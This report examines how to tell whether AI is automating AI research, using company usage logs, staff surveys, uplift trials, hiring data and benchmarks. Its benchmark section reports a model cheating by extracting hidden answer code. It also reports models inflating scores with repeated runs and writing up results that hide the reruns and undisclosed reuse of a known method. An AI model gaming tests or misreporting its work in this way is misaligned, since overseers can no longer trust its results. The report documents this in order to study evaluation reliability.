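The same could happen to research judgement. If AI tested every idea instead of choosing one, the rating for choosing ideas could stay at 2 while AI carried out the whole project. Bodkin and colleagues note that open-source projects have already run fully automated research loops in which nobody reviews the intermediate results. Their example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, in which agents experiment with training a small language model on a single GPU. Testing every idea is less practical for leading companies, but a low rating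 for research judgement is reassuring only while research still depends on it.

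## What AI companies' usage logs and staff surveys show

AI companies have more direct records than task ratings, which depend on someone's opinion of how much of the work AI did. They log how long agents run, what people ask them to do and how often the agents succeed, and they survey staff about how much AI helps. These records can show which work researchers handed over to AI first, but most of them measure activity, which can be high even when agents achieve little.

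OpenAI has published the most detailed logs, in two 2026 posts, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November). Its figures mix support work with research judgement because it counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

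Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites a later average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, from the November post. Over two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more agents working at once.

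In August agents supplied about three quarters of the combined hours at OpenAI, but hours don't measure how much of the research agents did. Suppose an engineer starts four agents on the same bug, each runs for eight hours, and the engineer uses only one of the fixes. The log shows four agent workdays, even if a colleague could have fixed the bug in a morning.

Spending has grown even faster than runtime. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used over $7,000. By October the median was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the highest bills reached $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. If a researcher's salary and benefits also came to $600,000, OpenAI would be spending as much on the researcher's agents as on the researcher.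 Its actual computing costs are probably lower, since it doesn't pay list prices for its own models.

AI use at OpenAI has also grown faster in research than in other departments. An earlier OpenAI analysis measured use by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. Median use in research was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering and 13 times in legal. These figures show how quickly researchers adopted agents, but not which parts of their work the agents did.

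The number of experiments per active experimenter also rose, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. However, OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly over that period. A team with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments without any help from agents, so the increase is weak evidence of how much the agents contributed.

### How often the agents succeed

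Success rates are a closer measure of useful work. Of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

In September OpenAI explained that its earlier success rates came from an AI classifier, which examined each session, estimated how long a person would have needed and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Support work is probably overrepresented in the figures as a result, because it is soon clear whether a repaired script works, while it may take months to learn whether advice on which idea to test further was right.

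The rise from 23% to 46% could also reflect better delegation, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If agents succeeded on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months, an increase in easy tasks from 26% of requests to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%.

Better delegation is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level tasks, which should have lowered the success rate. But agents still often needed help with longer work. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once during over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

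Success also varies greatly within support work. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate for checking training runs, but a 75% failure rate for complex inference coding (writing difficult code for running finished models). This roughly fits Owen's 2024 classification, which puts monitoring among the tasks that are easier to automate. It puts work on speed and memory use, an important part of inference code, among the unclear ones.

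### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January 2026, the largest share went to code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, but OpenAI singled out the increases in technical help and run monitoring as notable. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the total.

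Agents had therefore moved beyond coding, but mostly into other kinds of support work. The change showed in how researchers got help. Several teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding them to work on improving its systems instead. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they hadn't moved to another channel staffed by people.

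This is unusually direct evidence that agents have taken over part of a support role. Colleagues used to do this work for one another, and they stopped because fewer people asked. Runtime and token counts can't establish this, because they also rise when agents do work that nobody would otherwise have done.

The small share for planning is harder to interpret, because planning takes few words. An agent might write 200,000 tokens of code and then 500 tokens recommending that the team drop the idea. Planning would then make up about 0.25% of its output, even if the team always followed its advice. A better measure would be how often researchers ask agents for such recommendations and how often they follow them.

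In interviews in the November post, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had by September 2026. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. These insights concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

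If the researchers are right, agents moved from writing code to contributing important ideas within one generation of models. But the interviewees didn't say that Codex found the insights alone. A researcher might have asked the right question and recognised which of 50 answers mattered.

### Counting code at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known figures measure how much of the code added to its shared codebase was written by Claude. That share was a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, and over 80% by May 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes the September figure from a securities filing.

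These two percentages may not cover the same code. In May Anthropic said that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, while the figure of over 80% covered only lines merged into production. The production figure is conservative because Anthropic can't always trace which code Claude wrote, and because other software automatically generated some of the remaining code. People may therefore have been writing much less than 20% of production code by May.

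OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also said that AI writes 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* notes that such productivity claims help justify the company's investment. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026.

The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic has grown even more. It stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. According to Infobae, it was over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter. The filing may have used a broader definition of code, but even if it didn't, Anthropic's research is very unlikely to have become five times faster in three months. In October, METR estimated that the company's AI progress had sped up by a factor of only about two.

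Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. An agent may write 2,000 lines where a careful engineer would write 200, and the longer version counts ten times as much. An engineer who simplifies a program by deleting half of it may appear to have done very little. The count also leaves out research decisions, such as dropping an idea after one small test shows it won't work, which may save the team months of effort.

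Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the value of the fixes came from having fewer errors rather than from saving four years of engineering.

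Epoch AI tried to measure the effort behind code instead of its length. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code for Codex and asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need for each change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimated work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

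### What staff say about their own speed

Companies can also ask staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company's surveys for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, too few to establish a reliable trend.

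Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat smaller. The poll's question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, but many respondents may not have thought carefully about this condition. Suppose a researcher does four weeks' worth of work in one week, but half of that work was on a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. The researcher may report a fourfold gain, although the gain on the original project was only twofold.

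A trial that METR ran in early 2025 also suggests caution. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

The trial tested tools that are now far out of date, so we can't use it to judge whether AI speeds people up in December 2026. It still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, even on projects they know well.

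METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR concluded that the results probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI.

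To see how this biases the estimate, suppose a developer has two tasks. One takes 10 hours without AI and 9 with it. The other takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Across both tasks, AI cuts the time from 30 hours to 11, a saving of 63%. But a developer who dreads spending 20 hours on the second task may submit only the first, and the measured saving will then be 10%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

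METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Participants who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. All of these problems except the pay are likely to get worse as agents improve, which would make the most reliable way of measuring labour uplift harder to use as uplift becomes more important.

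METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants tried to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

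Participants all did the same task, so they couldn't hold back the work where AI would help most. But the trial measures only the gain from one model to the next, and its task, making a script run faster, is support work with a clear score. To learn about research judgement, METR would need a similar trial in which participants chose what to investigate, and a good way to score their choices.

### Speed, value and a hypothetical trade

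Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, about how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the results of the 2025 trial, reported less benefit than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

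Respondents' memories are only a weak check. They estimated that AI had already increased the value of their work by 1.3 times in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but it would be unwise to treat 1.3 as a measured starting point for a trend.

In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is the most they would give up, they value a team of six with agents about as much as a team of ten without. This implies a gain of about 1.7 times, which is within the range that METR found for value and well below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. Respondents might give up less headcount if the trade were real.

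### The decisions people still make

Anthropic had a classifier examine sessions with its coding agent and attribute each decision to Claude or to the user. This is more direct evidence than surveys of overall productivity, which can't show who chose the research and who carried it out. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest. Planning here means deciding what to build, which is much narrower than choosing a research programme.

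The evidence on Claude's research judgement is also mixed. Claude scored 64% in April 2026 on Anthropic's test of choosing the next step in a research session, but Anthropic had picked the 129 moments in that test because the researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

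The two results suggest that Claude could usefully offer a second opinion, with the researcher deciding whether to take it. To replace the researcher, Claude would have to do well without anyone knowing in advance which moments were difficult. If researchers make strong choices most of the time, a model that chooses better than they do when they make mistakes could still make the project worse by overruling their good decisions.

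Automation has also created more work for people to check. Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company now has Claude look for bugs in every proposed change before anyone merges it. Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Claude can therefore take over some of the checking.

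The records from both companies broadly support the predicted order. Researchers handed over coding first, then more of the troubleshooting and monitoring, and kept most of the planning themselves. At OpenAI, coding was the largest share of agent output in the January logs, and planning was still a minimal share seven months later. Neither company has published a consistent measure of research judgement over a long enough period to show when AI might take that over too.

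Agents can also begin to contribute to research judgement while people are still doing some of the hardest support work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents were still failing most complex inference coding tasks, but its researchers were already crediting Codex with helping to find important pretraining ideas. A forecaster who waits for all support work to be automated may therefore get the warning too late.

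## What hiring, headcount and layoffs show

If AI is taking over support work, AI companies should eventually need fewer engineers, operators and annotators per project. This might show up first at the companies with the best coding agents, but those companies are still hiring quickly. Most known cuts to support staff have been among data annotators, often for reasons that have little to do with automation.

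### Headcount at the leading companies

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) reports that years earlier, Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 within a year, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. Anthropic was therefore growing rapidly before it had a coding agent, and it kept growing after Claude began writing most of its code.

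OpenAI's numbers are less certain. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year, mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. But Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July, still put the headcount at roughly 4,500. Hiring may have been slow, or the chart may have repeated an old number. A forecaster can't use data that may be off by thousands of people to detect a 10% fall in engineering staff.

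Google DeepMind and Meta are harder still to follow, because Alphabet and Meta publish headcounts only for the whole company. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, affecting researchers as well as product and infrastructure staff. The division's head, Alexandr Wang, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. This was an ordinary reorganisation, so counting those jobs as a sign of automation would be a mistake.

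None of these totals separates support work from research judgement. A company could halve its infrastructure team and still report overall growth because it had doubled its sales force.

### What the companies are advertising for

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

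The low research figures don't by themselves show that AI is replacing researchers, because research's share of openings can fall while the number of research openings stays the same. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its list, which implies roughly 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. If the company had advertised the same 50 research jobs a year earlier on a list of 350, research would have dropped from 14% to 7% only because OpenAI had added sales jobs.

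Individual listings show more clearly which support work companies still want people to do. Anthropic was looking for a mechanical engineer to direct the design of data-centre cooling, and for staff to build training environments for its models. Anthropic and OpenAI were also still hiring engineers to improve their coding agents, which automate engineering work. Anthropic had five openings for Claude Code, and OpenAI had ten for Codex.

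*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) extended the method to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted an expert to make finished models run faster on Nvidia chips, which is close to the complex inference coding that OpenAI's agents usually fail at. DeepSeek advertised a data-centre operations job in Inner Mongolia, and MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres and keep its systems reliable.

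The largest difference between the two countries was in experience. Technical jobs at the American companies required 5.5 years on average, compared with 1.6 at the Chinese ones. Part of this gap exists because Wu and colleagues counted campus recruitment posts as requiring no experience. Among postings that stated a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years.

If coding agents replace junior engineers first, companies with better agents should ask for more experience, and the American companies have better agents. But Chinese companies have other reasons to hire graduates. The government presses universities to find jobs for graduates through campus recruitment, and ByteDance runs a programme aimed at students and recent graduates. Campus posts accounted for nearly 20% of open engineering roles in the Chinese data. Data from a single point in time can't separate these explanations. Evidence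 that agents are replacing junior engineers would be stronger if the experience required at the same companies rose each time their agents improved.

A more basic weakness of postings, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, is that one listing might produce ten hires, one or none. Postings also cover only the jobs a company wants to fill, so they may not show when a company stops replacing engineers who leave.

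### Why headcount can rise while AI does more of the work

The number of engineers a company needs is the amount of engineering it wants divided by the amount each engineer produces. Suppose a company has 300 engineers and AI triples what each of them gets done. If the company still wants the same amount of engineering, it needs only 100 engineers. But cheaper engineering makes more projects worth doing. If the company now wants four times as much engineering as it did originally, it needs 400 engineers.

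| Output per engineer | Engineering wanted | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Starting level | 300 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 200 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 400 |
| 9 times | 4 times | 133 |

The last row matters most for anyone using headcount as a warning sign. If agents keep improving after the company runs out of worthwhile engineering to add, the same process that raised its staff from 300 to 400 cuts it to 133. Headcount would therefore have been misleading throughout the earlier growth.

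How much extra engineering a company wants depends partly on the price of engineering. Economists call this sensitivity to price the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, spending on engineering stays the same when the price falls, and above 1 it rises. If tripling output cut the price to a third, an elasticity of about 1.26 would be enough to quadruple demand. But this ignores the cost of agents. If an engineer's agents cost half as much as the engineer, the price of a piece of work falls only to a half, and quadrupling demand would take an elasticity of 2.

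Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A company with that many new customers has more servers to keep running and more outages to fix, so it would probably have hired many more engineers even if coding agents had never improved.

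The pattern may extend beyond AI companies. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which draws on over a billion job advertisements, found that the companies most exposed to AI were adding staff faster than the least exposed. This is only a correlation, and the exposed companies may be in industries that were growing anyway.

Staff can also change what they do without changing jobs. Chan and colleagues expect that automation could shift people towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. An engineer who used to spend four days a week writing code and one reviewing it might now do the reverse. Payroll records would still show the same person with the same title, even though AI had taken over most of their original work.

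### Cuts to data annotation

In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 people, about a third of its annotation team. xAI told the workers it was scaling back general "AI tutors" in favour of specialists in fields such as science, finance and medicine, and announced it would expand the specialist team tenfold.

The data supplier Scale AI had dismissed 200 employees and ended its work with 500 contractors that July. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that the company had built up its generative AI business too quickly. Scale had just sold a 49% stake to Meta, and some of Meta's rivals then reduced their business with Scale. That lost business could cause Scale to shrink even if the industry bought as much human data as before.

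The layoffs that look most like automation were at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rated answers from Google's AI products. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 of these raters. According to internal documents WIRED saw, the company appeared to be using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. Some raters were also in dispute with the company over pay and conditions, so the cause of the layoffs is uncertain even in this case.

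Total spending on human data can help distinguish automation from a move towards specialists. Spending should fall if AI is replacing annotators, but it may hold up if companies are replacing generalists with fewer, better-paid specialists. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human data roles at xAI six months after the layoffs, which fits a move towards specialists better than automation.

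But the two explanations overlap. Once a company's model can judge ordinary answers as well as a generalist can, the company has little use for the generalist's labels and needs a chemist or a lawyer to find the remaining mistakes. The move towards specialists is therefore weak evidence that AI has taken over the easier part of annotation. It is much weaker evidence about research judgement, because a chemist who marks a model's answers isn't choosing what the company studies.

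The leading companies also don't directly employ most of the people who do this work. Denain and Hutcheson found no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which tend to use outside suppliers or to keep such hiring less visible. If one of these companies replaced contract annotators with a model, its headcount wouldn't change.

### Entry-level software jobs

Payroll records from the wider economy are much better data, though they cover software work in general rather than AI research. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering millions of American workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared employment changes across age groups.

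After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers that age had fallen nearly 20% from its peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. The 13% estimate compares workers at the same firm over the same period, so company-wide job cuts could not produce it.

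The remaining dispute is about shocks that hit young programmers in particular. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Interest rates rose in 2022, and a change in American tax law that year made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years. The fall also began soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do very little programming by itself, so it is hard to attribute the early part to AI. Two findings by Brynjolfsson and colleagues do point to AI. The pattern remained after they left out technology firms, and it appeared mainly in occupations where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or check their work.

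*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) uses résumé and job-posting data from about 285,000 American firms. Firms that had advertised for people to bring in generative AI later employed fewer juniors than comparable firms that had not, mainly because they hired fewer rather than dismissed more. But firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. For instance, they may already have been planning to cut costs.

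In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, to official records of their pay and hours. It found almost no effect two years after ChatGPT appeared, ruling out average effects larger than 1%. An average over all workers could hide a fall in the hiring of beginners, so this result doesn't flatly contradict the American ones.

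All three studies rely mostly on data from before coding agents could handle long tasks, so they can't show how agents have affected employment in 2026. They do suggest watching how many new graduates are hired into engineering, which should fall well before total headcount does. A firm can stop hiring beginners immediately and at little cost, whereas dismissing experienced staff is expensive and hard to reverse.

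Layoffs of engineers would probably be a late warning of automated research. Anthropic was still growing months after Claude had started writing most of its production code, so anyone waiting for the company to lay off engineers would have missed one of the largest changes in support work so far.

### Comparing computing costs with wages

A company that moves work from people to agents spends less on wages and more on computing for each unit of research. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, which is the part spent on things such as computing rather than on people. Unlike headcount, this measure would show automation even at a growing company.

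Anthropic's accounts allow a crude comparison of spending on computing and staff. Computing and infrastructure cost about $5.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 48% of revenue. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports staff costs for the third quarter, which work out at $106,920 per employee per month. On these figures, Anthropic spent a little over three dollars on computing for every dollar on staff, though the two totals come from different quarters.

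That ratio can't measure how much research is automated. The computing figure covers serving customers as well as research, and the pay figure includes sales staff and lawyers. Pay also depends on the value of the company's shares. Stock-based pay rose nearly eightfold, from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Computing costs in the second quarter were four times those of a year earlier. If other pay had risen as fast as stock-based pay, the ratio would have roughly halved, even though Claude took over far more of the work that year.

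The price and timing of computing contracts also add noise to the ratio. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the company's third-quarter loss to short-term deals for extra capacity. Such deals could push the ratio up sharply in one quarter and down in the next, regardless of any change in how work is divided between people and agents.

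Restricting the ratio to research would only partly help. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research computing and $500 million on research staff, a ratio of 2. If it doubles its spending on computing to run larger experiments, the ratio rises to 4 without any automation. If it instead spends an extra $100 million on agents and cuts $100 million from the wages of support staff, the ratio rises only to 2.75.

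A more useful ratio would compare the cost of running agents on support tasks with the wages of the people who do those tasks. In the same example, with support wages starting at $200 million and no agents, this ratio would rise from 0 to 1 if agents took over half the work, but stay at 0 if the company only bought a larger cluster. Companies would have to record what each agent was doing, which OpenAI already does when it sorts agent output by type of research work. They would also need to value computing at constant prices. Otherwise, if the cost of running a model halved, the company would appear to have handed half the work back to people.

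## Engineering benchmarks compared with tests of original research

Benchmarks can give an earlier signal than hiring or accounts, and they allow a direct comparison between support work and original research. If AI is taking over support work first, models should get close to full marks on engineering tests while still doing badly on tests of original research.

That is roughly what has happened. But researchers have run only a few tests of original research, nearly all in 2026, and these tests differ from the engineering benchmarks in several ways at once.

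### How quickly AI mastered the engineering tests

In SWE-bench, a model receives an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must fix the bug with a change that passes the project's own tests. According to a comment under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the best score was about 64% when the AI 2027 forecast came out in April 2025, and 75% around GPT-5's release that August. Trilogy AI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November on SWE-bench Verified, a version with human-checked tasks. By June 2026 Anthropic considered SWE-bench saturated, two years after models had scored in the low single digits. A saturated test can't distinguish a good model from an excellent one, because both score close to the maximum.

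CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can take the code and data behind a published paper, get the code running and reproduce the results. In September 2024 the best agent completed about 21% of the hardest tasks. According to the leaderboard page *Claude Code*, later models running in Anthropic's coding agent scored 47% (Sonnet 4), 62% (Sonnet 4.5) and 78% (Opus 4.5). Aigazine reports that a manual recheck of the marking raised Opus 4.5's score to 95%. On 3 December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who run the leaderboard, declared the benchmark solved.

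Better models were only part of the reason. In the announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Kapoor explains that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the agent software the leaderboard had been using. The official scores had therefore made AI look much further from replicating papers than it was. Poor agent software could also hide a model's ability in a test of original research.

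Other engineering tests are closer to AI research. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset, and compares agents' scores with the human leaderboards. RE-Bench sets seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes both as tests that a program can score. In both, someone has already chosen the problem and the measure of success. METR (2026) cautions that agents may solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve methods that experts have already optimised heavily.

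METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but measuring it requires tasks that the best models sometimes fail. Claude 3 Opus had a 50% horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two years later. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which reached the 16-hour limit mentioned earlier.

| Test | Early result | Later result | When it stopped separating the best models |
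|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Low single digits | 80.9% (November 2025, Verified version) | By June 2026 |
| CORE-Bench, hardest level | About 21% (September 2024) | About 95% (December 2025) | December 2025 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 4 minutes (March 2024) | At least 16 hours (April 2026) | May 2026 |

Cheating soon made the horizon harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20 has a success rate of 60% if the cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluators drop those tasks, and 80% if they count them as solved.

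The growth in time horizons is also less even than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. About three of the roughly eight doublings between Claude 3 Opus and Mythos Preview fall within the 2-to-30-minute range.

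Individual horizons are also uncertain, partly because METR often has only a few human attempts at a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were off by as much as people's times usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

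On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, and some that were more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The longer tasks allow the test to measure more capable systems, although METR had to estimate how long people would need for them.

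Anthropic's own test shows similar progress. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

### Rediscovering a published method

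InnovationEval tests whether AI can rediscover something it hasn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the discovery, a recent post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, and asked them to invent something better. Neither model had internet access, so each had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next.

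Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only the improvements that the task allowed, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. If a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of 20 runs will score nearly 52 on average, so a change that does nothing can seem to add two points. The transcripts show that the models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described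 the new mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely mentioned the existing work behind them.

A manager relying on such reports would have to check every result, which would take much of the time automation should save. For the same reason, companies' own accounts of automated research are harder to trust unless someone has rerun the experiments.

Owen and Bye also tested two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. In a separate test, they gave Fable 5 the paper's text. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. None of the three models matched the original result.

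Supplying the idea didn't fully solve the problem for the first two models, so some of their shortfall must lie in carrying it out. That may be plain engineering, but it may also be a more modest kind of judgement than inventing a method requires. For example, when Fable 5.1's first attempts failed, it had to decide whether SDPO was wrong for the task or its own implementation was faulty. Research judgement and support work are hard to separate in a decision like this, and a single score for the whole project doesn't separate them.

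InnovationEval also sets a standard that many human researchers might fail to meet, because it compares AI with a successful published paper rather than with a typical researcher who has 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO.

### Two papers that their authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues used questions that no program could grade. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on each. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

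The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for GPUs. The authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the other paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the agent software. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

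The agents also started with good ideas, which the authors found similar to their own early approaches, but they showed poor judgement when they tested them. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and used data with artificial changes to reject all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

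Feedback didn't help much. The agents could ask another AI to review their drafts, and in 15 rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

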